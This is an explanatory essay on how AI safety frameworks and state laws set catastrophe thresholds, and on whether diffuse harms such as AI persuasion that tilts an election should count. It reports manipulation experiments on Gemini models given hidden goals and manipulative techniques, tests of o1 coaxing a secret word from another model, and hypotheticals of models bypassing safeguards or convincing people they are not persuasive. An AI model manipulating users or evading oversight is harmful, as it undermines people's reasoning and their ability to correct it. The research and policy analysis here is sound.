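# Setting catastrophe thresholds for harms that are tiny per person but vast in aggregate

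## What counts as a catastrophe in AI safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or to continue developing. In a framework, the developer names the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and commits to certain precautions if a test finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first detailed frameworks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the evaluation organisation METR, each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, according to an update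 to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or do research on their own. The typical feared outcome is a discrete disaster, such as an attack on a power grid. It begins on a particular date, and investigators can later work out whom it hurt. Diffuse harm has no such date and falls on very many people, with a small expected effect on each. For example, a model that talks to hundreds of millions of people might shift their opinions very slightly and change who wins an election without injuring any of them. Developers, lawmakers and researchers disagree about whether and how a safety framework should grade diffuse harm.

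### Capability thresholds and limits on risk

Frameworks rely largely on if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer committing to add security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. The "if" condition is a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safeguards or stops release.

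OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each danger the company tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI has committed to halt further development at that point until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to meet a Critical threshold, the one for cybersecurity. According to the announcement, Astra can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them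 without a human guiding each step.

All of this concerns what a model can do. Risk depends on more than that: on how many people try to misuse the model, how often they succeed, and how much damage follows. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm done by a success. The contribution of AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, summed over all types of attack. Take invented numbers. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed and each success costs a million dollars, the expected harm is $100 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 3% adds $200 million. The same model adds less if only vetted customers can use it, and may add more if anyone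 can download it and strip out its safeguards, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the result by a further factor for the conditions of release. Its ability is the same in each case, and only the risk differs.

A developer could limit risk directly by not releasing a model if the expected additional harm exceeds a set amount. Google comes closer to this than OpenAI does. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks describes tasks the model can perform, while Google's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", so the same model may cross OpenAI's threshold before it crosses Google's. But Google doesn't attach a number to that phrase. Bengio and colleagues report that safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power. They add that suitable thresholds are especially hard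 to set for risks with wide societal impacts, which include most diffuse harms.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from older high-risk industries. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%. None of the twelve developers expressed the risk it would accept as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI earned a little credit for putting figures on severity, but the raters could not tell what probability of severe harm it would tolerate.

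### Severity floors

A threshold of either type requires a severity floor, which is the level of harm an outcome must reach before it counts. In a footnote on the first page of its 2025 framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company set the floor this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it notes that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. The 2023 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same order of economic damage but was less specific about the human toll, referring to severe harm to, or the death of, "many individuals". The current figures may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

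Stelling and colleagues found no explicit link between OpenAI's capability thresholds and its definition of severe harm. The criticism is fair, though OpenAI does briefly describe the associated danger beside each threshold. For the Critical level in biology, it mentions millions of deaths, far above the floor set by that definition. For the High level in cybersecurity, it gives no figure. It says that automation might upset the balance between attackers and defenders by increasing the volume of existing attacks, and that a model which can also work alone for long stretches and bypass OpenAI's safeguards could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate all other risks. Readers cannot tell from this whether OpenAI expects damage of $200 billion or $2 billion. The floor helps OpenAI apply severity, one of its five tests for deciding which subjects belong in the framework, but nobody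 outside the company can derive a particular threshold from it.

Lawmakers have chosen much lower floors. The Californian and New York laws on frontier AI, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, concern risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI adopted similar figures in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document it published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. It also kept the older floor, since OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore has two floors, whose dollar amounts differ by a factor of at least a hundred.

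For diffuse harm, a few words in the legal version matter more than the amounts. The 2026 document refers to deaths or losses "arising from a single incident". The 2025 definition has no such condition and no time limit, so it leaves open whether many small losses can add up to severe harm. The difference matters for cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That yearly total meets OpenAI's 2025 figure for severe harm. But losses in the 859,532 complaints the FBI received in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint, and a rule applied to one incident at a time would exclude almost all of them.

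Meta's framework already includes one harm of this type. The outcomes Meta says it must prevent include widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues. Financial losses are easy to add up because they share a common unit, and few people would dispute that a thousand losses of a thousand dollars come to a million dollars. Opinions, habits and votes have no such unit.

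### Three kinds of diffuse harm

Diffuse harm can be a small effect on nearly everyone. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If bad financial advice cost each of them $300 a year, the total would be $210 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's floor. If flattery from an assistant left each of them slightly worse at judging their own work, the loss might be just as real, but it would not meet any floor because it involves no deaths and has not been given a dollar value.

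Aggregate harm can also consist of grave injuries to a very small share of a very large number of users. Suppose an assistant's replies lead 1 user in 100,000 to serious self-injury. Among 700 million users, that is 7,000 people. Each is harmed as severely as the victims of a disaster, and the count reaches the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition. But there is no single incident. Because the injuries happen in different places over months or years, and some of the victims would have come to harm anyway, it takes statistics to show that the assistant contributed.

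Finally, small influences on many people can together change a collective outcome. An election is the clearest example, but bank runs and falls in vaccination that let a disease return work the same way. The people influenced need not be harmed themselves. A voter who changes her mind suffers no measurable injury or financial loss. The damage, if any, is to the result, and it occurs all at once when enough votes change to elect a different candidate. Mass persuasion by AI belongs mainly in this category, so thresholds based on deaths and financial losses fit it poorly.

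### Measuring a small effect

The effect per person is the average change in belief or behaviour that exposure causes among the people exposed. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the exposure, so researchers use a control group. Suppose they recruit 2,000 voters and pick half at random to discuss an election with an assistant that leans towards one candidate. The other half, the control group, discuss cooking with it. A week later, 52% of those who discussed the election favour the candidate, against 50% of the control group, so the estimated effect is two percentage points. If the researchers had only asked the same people before and after the conversation, they might have credited the assistant with a shift that a televised debate had caused in everybody.

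An average shift of two points may mean that 2 people in 100 moved towards the candidate and the rest didn't move, or that 5 moved towards the candidate and 3 moved away. It may also be due to chance, which often produces a gap that large between groups of 1,000. By the standard formula for comparing two shares near 50%, researchers need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of two points at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of a tenth of a point requires about 3.9 million people in each group, or somewhat fewer if researchers know how the participants leaned beforehand. Effects of that size can matter in an election, but ordinary experiments are too small to detect them.

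Reach is the number of people exposed to an influence. Multiplying it by the effect per person gives a first estimate of the total effect. Developers give reach some consideration. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, lists the scope of a deployment among the factors in judging the risk that remains after safeguards. The estimate holds only if the effect is as large in daily life as in the study and is correlated, meaning that it pushes people in the same direction. An assistant that nudged half its users to the left and half to the right by equal amounts could change many people's minds without changing the totals.

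### One hundred million voters

Suppose that 100 million people vote in a two-candidate election, and all of them use an assistant whose answers lean slightly towards candidate B. As a result, 1 in every 1,000 voters switches from candidate A to B, and nobody switches the other way. The average voter's chance of choosing B rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, but 100,000 votes switch. Each switch takes one vote from A and gives one to B, so the margin shifts by 200,000 votes.

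A still wins if A would have won by two million votes, but if A would have won by 180,000 (50,090,000 votes to 49,910,000), B wins by 20,000. No one is injured and no property is damaged in either case, so the harm is zero by any of the floors above.

Expected harm, as Anterola and colleagues calculate it, does not settle the matter. With N at 100 million and P at 1 in 1,000, the product is 100,000 changed votes, but the formula also requires h, the harm of a single success. One can argue that h is zero because no voter is noticeably worse off, or that each tilted answer at least slightly wrongs the person who receives it. One can also deny that the harm can be assigned to single votes at all, because the same 100,000 switches decide one election and make no difference to another. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is also an assumption, and only evidence can show whether AI persuasion achieves it outside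 a thought experiment.

There are four competing views on how a safety framework should treat diffuse harms, which are tiny for each person but vast in aggregate. The first is that catastrophe thresholds should exclude them, leaving them to usage rules, monitoring and ordinary law. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is consistent with this view, since it handles persuasion outside the framework. The second would grade how strongly a model can sway one person, as Google does with an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. The third would grade the total harm across everyone affected, so a weak influence on a huge number of people could count as much as a strong influence on a few. The fourth would grade the damage to elections and institutions themselves, even if no one can identify a particular person who was harmed.

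## The case for leaving diffuse harms out

People who want catastrophe thresholds to exclude diffuse harms may still take those harms seriously, but they would reserve safety frameworks for disasters that leave no time to respond. A framework lets a developer hold back a model before anything has gone wrong, based on tests and an account of what might happen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that the risks that merit such unusual measures are large in scale, have a credible pathway to extreme harm, and could have effects that are "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered".

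OpenAI applied much the same reasoning in April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from the new version of its framework. The 2023 version had graded models on persuasion alongside cybersecurity and weapons.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI now sets thresholds and mandatory safeguards for a danger only if it meets all five of these criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm.
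- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario ends in harm that reaches OpenAI's severity floor.
- Net new: without frontier AI, and with tools such as those of 2021, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost, or with so few resources or skills.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms immediately, or no feasible measure can prevent them.

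OpenAI wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without explaining which of these criteria they fail. Checking persuasion against each criterion gives a less clear-cut answer than that statement suggests.

Persuasion could plausibly cause severe harm if long causal chains count. An assistant could talk enough parents out of vaccination for a disease to return and kill thousands. The case is harder to make for a tilted election, because the chain has to continue past the result to, say, a war or a financial collapse under the new government, and a critic can doubt every step.

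Measurability is a bigger problem. Researchers can test whether a model changes minds in an experiment, but OpenAI wants a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. A model that moves the average person by a tenth of a percentage point can do little with 10,000 users but can decide a close election with 100 million, and its test score is the same in both cases. Tests of biological knowledge have a similar gap because they don't measure how many people would attempt an attack, but a single successful attack can kill thousands.

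Whether persuasion is severe depends on what one counts as the harm. The vaccination case could meet the minimum severity, but the election case cannot if the only harm is that the wrong candidate won.

The net-new criterion is the hardest to apply. Parties, broadcasters and foreign governments could already try to sway elections in 2021. But OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it much cheaper or opens it to new actors. Suppose a campaign wanted a ten-minute conversation with each of 100 million voters. That would take 16.7 million hours and cost about $333 million if canvassers were paid $20 an hour. If an AI assistant could do it for a cent per conversation, the cost would fall to $1 million, which far more groups could afford. Persuasion would then meet the criterion if the conversations worked.

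The remaining requirement is that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Opinions usually shift slowly, and people can change them back, but an election result arrives overnight. A court may annul a result because of fraud, but it is hard to imagine one doing so because voters believed a slanted answer. Voters can choose again in a few years, but that is only a partial remedy because it can't undo everything the winner does in the meantime.

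So the best ground for the exclusion is severity, as OpenAI's own explanation suggests. OpenAI's stated reason is that the framework is for risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms", with a footnote to the figures for deaths and damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, disagrees in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He could find no technical explanation except the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

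OpenAI does not apply that definition evenly. It tracks AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The danger it describes is that new capabilities and risks emerge faster than the company can oversee them, and it attaches no deaths or dollar losses to this. The harm would come later and by some other route, as it would with a tilted election. A defender could reasonably reply that research running at five times its usual speed leaves less time to react than an election cycle does, but that argument rests on speed and remedy rather than severity.

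OpenAI's framework also has a second tier, called Research Categories, for abilities that fail the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. This tier includes nuclear and radiological abilities, even though OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so being hard to measure did not keep an ability out. Persuasion is still absent from the tier, and Mowshowitz objected to that as well. The five criteria may explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but they don't explain why it didn't keep studying it within the framework.

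### Where persuasion went

OpenAI argued that many of the challenges of AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and it assigned the subject to several other parts of its work. The Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse, including covert influence operations. It promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are, how they affect users' emotional well-being and whether they are biased. It also supports technical standards and state laws for recording where digital content came from.

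Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and would instead monitor how people used them afterwards.

OpenAI can close the account of a customer who breaks its rules, and records of origin help people recognise a forged video. Neither measure does much about an assistant whose ordinary answers lean slightly towards one candidate, because no campaigner is behind it and nothing is forged. Of the measures OpenAI listed, only its rules for model behaviour and its work on bias address that case.

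OpenAI has since brought manipulation back into a published framework, though without a threshold. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and includes election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion under it. For the other three, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of model ability and says it estimates how severe and probable the harm is. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It believes monitoring after release may deal with manipulation risks better than tests before release.

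The older framework may soon change too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, promises an approach that goes beyond the current Preparedness Framework. It describes changes to monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention persuasion. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify its Astra model.

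### Meta's version of the last criterion

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Meta had influenced its criteria. Meta (2025) had published its Frontier AI Framework two months earlier, with four conditions for including a risk: plausible, catastrophic, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI copied the last almost word for word. Meta had defined "catastrophic" only as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, and OpenAI replaced it with "severe" and a set of figures. OpenAI also added measurability as a separate condition, whereas Meta's plausibility condition had required that its staff be able to simulate the threat.

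Meta wanted practical criteria that would lead to evidence-based decisions. It preferred to focus on the most urgent outcomes, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, rather than spread its efforts over many theoretical risks.

Because Meta's phrase uses "or", a harm that builds up over decades can still qualify if nobody can repair it. The criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable, so anyone who uses it to exclude persuasion has to show that people can undo the damage, not just that opinions change gradually.

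Meta did not read the criterion strictly. Its list includes large-scale fraud and scams, which reach their victims separately over weeks or months and cause many losses that are recoverable in principle. Apparently a diffuse harm could qualify if it caused financial losses. Persuasion was not included. It is also missing from the successor document, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the original two areas and adds loss of control.

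### The same choice in law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also define catastrophe by deaths, serious injuries and financial damage. Their lower thresholds of 50 people or a billion dollars cover many smaller disasters, but no dollar threshold, however low, would cover a changed election.

SB 53 also has the "single incident" condition that appears in OpenAI's 2026 document. This is one reason Anterola and colleagues do not treat their estimate of annual cybercrime as directly comparable with the legal figure. Suppose an assistant's poor advice costs ten million people $200 each. The total is $2 billion, twice the floor. A lawyer could argue that this was a single incident if the losses all came from one faulty update on one afternoon, but that would be very hard to argue if they built up over a year of separate conversations.

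A clause that counts only harm from a single incident has practical advantages. An incident has a date on which a duty to report can begin, and investigators can ask what the model contributed to it. A yearly total has neither advantage, and almost any product with hundreds of millions of users will be associated with a billion dollars of losses somewhere. But these are reasons of convenience, and they don't show that $2 billion lost in small amounts is less bad than $2 billion lost at once.

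The July 2026 proposal for common thresholds across companies also leaves out persuasion. Anterola and colleagues cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research because the main developers already track them. They do not argue that persuasion matters less. If regulators adopted the proposal as it stands, the common rules would omit persuasion because a few companies had left it out of their own.

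### What the argument needs

OpenAI defended its decision in a single paragraph. A fuller defence starts with the money and time lost when a model is held back. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests had suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

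Users also lose when a developer withholds a good model, and if the concern is persuasion, it is unclear that they gain anything in return. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, a success that would count as a warning sign under a threshold for persuasive ability.

These arguments weigh strongly against halting a release over persuasion, but they only weakly support leaving persuasion out of the framework. Even OpenAI's High level allows a release once safeguards are in place, and a Research Category requires only study. A developer could test every model for political lean and persuasive power, publish the results and fix any problems it found, at a small fraction of the cost of the August pause.

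The next step in the argument is that developers should reserve the burdensome remedy for harms they can't correct afterwards. Nobody can recall a released pathogen, but a company that finds its assistant leaning towards one party can retrain it and give every user the corrected version by the following week. This works only while the company controls the model. In the document that introduced the criterion, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly, and a developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. Meta was therefore among the companies least able to rely on correcting a model after release.

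Mowshowitz accepts that a framework can omit harms that society can deal with after they start. His deeper objection is that people might not stop or undo the harm from persuasion, because they "would be persuaded not to". People normally regard their beliefs as true, so they see nothing to repair. A sufficiently persuasive model could even convince people that it was not very persuasive, though Mowshowitz thinks the problem begins well below that extreme.

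The force of this objection depends on the size of the effect. If a model can convince almost anyone of almost anything, the objection is decisive, because the people who would have to correct the harm are among those it has convinced. If it moves 1 voter in 1,000, the other 999 are as able to object as they were before. But a small effect can still block its own correction through institutions, without deeply persuading any voter. For example, a candidate who wins because of the lean may appoint the regulator who would investigate it.

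Defenders of the exclusion also argue that slow harms can be caught in time. A discrete disaster may be the first sign that a model was dangerous, whereas public opinion takes months to change, which gives researchers time to notice and developers time to respond. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, but a slow harm can still go unnoticed if its effect on each person is small. Detecting a shift of a tenth of a point takes millions of people in each group, and if nearly everyone uses the same assistant, there may be no unexposed group. Investigators of influence operations look for coordinated accounts, which a general lean in an assistant's answers doesn't produce.

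Finally, a category that nobody can measure could weaken the rest of the framework. An anonymous AI safety researcher quoted by Goldman and Kahn thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. He considered the risk hard to evaluate before release, and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than the danger that a model helps with a weapons attack or a cyberattack. If a threshold is so vague that no model can fail it, staff may learn to take the other thresholds less seriously. A threshold for political persuasion would also draw the developer into disputes over which answers are slanted, and people who lose trust in its judgments there could come to distrust its judgments about biology.

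The difficulty of measuring diffuse harms is the best part of the case for leaving them out, although developers and researchers respond to weak measurement inconsistently. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical floor, but they kept biology in their proposal and identified the research still needed. For automated AI research, where measurement was also weak, they proposed tracking the pace of AI progress instead of estimating harm, and reacting when a model breaks the usual trend. OpenAI responded to weak measurement by removing persuasion.

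Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Her point counts against any defence that rests on a small average effect, since an average of a tenth of a point could mean no effect on most people and a large one on a few. Neither critic showed that persuasion meets OpenAI's criteria, but both gave reasons to keep testing for it.

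### The verdict on the 100 million voters

On this view, a developer may release an assistant that moves 1 voter in 1,000 from candidate A to candidate B, even if that shift is enough to put B in office.

A defender can accept this. A newspaper with a large readership may also tilt a close election, and no law requires it to prove that it won't before it prints. If the developer discovers the lean a year later, it can correct the assistant before the next vote, although B still serves out the term. The case is harder if the developer finds the lean before release. OpenAI's rules on political manipulation and its work on bias would give it a reason to fix the problem, but the Preparedness Framework would not require it to delay the release until the problem was fixed.

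## The case for grading how strongly a model can sway one person

A developer that wants its safety framework to cover persuasion can grade how well its model persuades people. Researchers have the model argue with volunteers and count how many change their minds. Once the model becomes persuasive enough, the developer adds safeguards or holds it back. OpenAI did this from December 2023 until April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from its framework. Google added its own threshold five months later, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has proposed a numerical one.

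### OpenAI's four levels

In its framework, OpenAI (2023) graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area of danger. For persuasion, the level depended on what kind of human effort a model's output could match.

| Level | How persuasive the model's output is | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Such articles are already very common and have little impact |
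| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable source, or a conversation with a random person | The model would significantly help biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | The model could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Enough to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | The model would be a superhuman persuader, and a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

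OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it was rated High or below. So OpenAI could release a model as persuasive as a typical op-ed to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative and expected to refine them.

OpenAI rated both GPT-4o and o1, its leading models of 2024, as Medium. According to OpenAI's GPT-4o safety report, the company compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers on political topics. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human articles in 3 of 12 comparisons, which put its text just over the threshold for Medium. Its voice rated only Low, because a spoken conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 65% as much as one with a human. For o1, OpenAI used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit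 forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters found the model's replies more persuasive than human ones roughly 80 to 90% of the time. In other tests, o1 tried to persuade a second AI model to hand over money or say a secret word.

Tests like these can separate Low from Medium, since OpenAI defined both by ordinary writing and conversation. They are much less useful for High, because researchers can't recruit a control group of country-wide change agents, and OpenAI's definition doesn't settle who would count as one. A politician or preacher who changes a country usually also has followers, a reputation and years to work, so a model that out-argues most Reddit users has matched only part of what makes such a person effective.

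### The terms of Google's level

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced Google's threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. There is only one level, and in version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, Google defines it in a single long sentence. Nearly every phrase in it narrows what counts:

- The model must have "manipulative capabilities". Google DeepMind's researchers use "manipulation" for influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, as opposed to persuasion by facts and evidence.
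- It must be able to change people "systematically and substantially". Google gives no figure, but an occasional success or a slight shift would presumably not be enough.
- It must change both beliefs and behaviour, so a model that altered opinions and left everyone acting as before would fall short.
- It must do this in "identified high stakes contexts", which Google chooses in advance.
- The change must come about "over the course of interactions with the model". That covers a chatbot talking to a voter. It doesn't obviously cover a propagandist who uses the model to write posts that the voter reads elsewhere.
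- The result must reasonably be additional expected harm at severe scale, where "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

Google calls the level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. It also classifies the level as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's abilities to cause harm. That definition doesn't cover an assistant that leans towards one candidate because of a quirk in its training, since no threat actor is involved.

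Google could still release a model that reaches the level, but it would first have to build safeguards, test them, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also recommends protecting such a model against theft to the same standard as one that helps with weapons or cyberattacks. It decided against costlier protection, partly because it expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly. In the April update, Google added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. It created one for weapons and one for models that might evade human control, but none for manipulation, where one might have caught weaker influences.

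### How Gemini models scored

Google sets an alert threshold below the level itself, meant to warn that a model might reach that level before the next round of tests.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of Gemini 3 Pro on 610 people in the UK. Some discussed a topic with the model, which had instructions to persuade them of a set position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Researchers recorded each person's opinion before and after, then offered them the chance to sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures. It did not do statistically significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it used manipulative techniques more often. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the level and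 that the results were not near the alert threshold.

It published no figure for that threshold alongside the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), which summarizes tests on the next version, reports that the largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and again below the alert threshold.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. If 20% of the flashcard readers changed their minds, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.6 would raise that to 0.9, meaning that about 47% of the people who talked to the model changed theirs. So a model can more than double the share of people who change their minds in an experiment without reaching Google's alarm threshold. The threshold may well be right, given how much a laboratory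 experiment differs from an election, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing what it is or how Google chose it.

### Nine experiments with 10,101 people

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a much larger study that used the same method. It consisted of nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Of the 10,101 participants, 3,590 were in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

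Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, participants split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks.

About a third of them then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a particular direction. In half of these conversations, the "steered" condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the "unsteered" condition, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone or make up information.

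Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. One cost them nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The other required them to risk or give up part of their payment for the study by donating to a campaign group, investing a bonus, or paying for a trial of the supplement. Participants thought they were spending real money, but the researchers explained at the end that the campaign groups and products did not exist.

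The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who began neutral or on the side the model was promoting moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They counted a belief as flipped if someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Outcome | Cards | Unsteered model | Steered model |
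|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
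| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed beliefs most in finance and least in health, where the unsteered version was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were unusually convincing because they were written as reviews by other users, and that safety training may have made the model stiff on medical subjects. Participants did find the model repetitive when it discussed health.

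People's behaviour changed less than their beliefs. On public policy, the share of opponents who changed sides was 15 percentage points higher with the unsteered model than with the cards, but the model raised petition signatures by only about 5 points, and the small rise in donations could have been chance. In health, neither version had a detectable effect on behaviour. Since Google's level requires a change in behaviour as well as belief, a developer that tested only opinions would overstate how close a model was to that level.

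Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health experiments, Indians were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to act. A developer that tests only in Britain, as Google DeepMind did for its Gemini 3 Pro assessment, could misjudge how strongly its model sways people elsewhere.

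The researchers also had another AI model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the steered model's replies and in 8.8% of the unsteered model's, but the two models' effects did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, while disparaging a group of people or casting doubt on sources such as the news was correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since a model might well appeal to fear because the person is already resisting. The AI judge was also unreliable, as it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of hard ones.

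The link between attempts and success was stronger in finance and health, where steering produced significantly more belief change on three of the four measures. One of these was health flips, where the gap was 14 points. But the researchers did not count techniques in those conversations, so it is unclear which techniques helped, if any.

Google has reason, then, to grade a model mainly by its success rather than by how often it tries. But its measure of success includes every change of mind, whether the model frightened the participant or offered a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues recognise this and call the measure "persuasive efficacy". The main test for Google's manipulation level therefore measures persuasion of any kind. If the worry is that a model could sway an election, this broader test is more useful, since an honest but one-sided case can also win votes.

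A regulator can draw only limited conclusions from the percentages, for two reasons. First, the cards argued for the same side as the model, so the study measures how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not its effect on someone who would otherwise have seen nothing. Second, King (2026) warned in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

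### The 60% line from Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory did publish a number. Its system has a "red line" for intolerable danger, at which a developer should suspend work on a model or withdraw it. A lower "yellow line" calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which introduced the idea, describes the yellow line as an early warning that a model's abilities are approaching a dangerous level.

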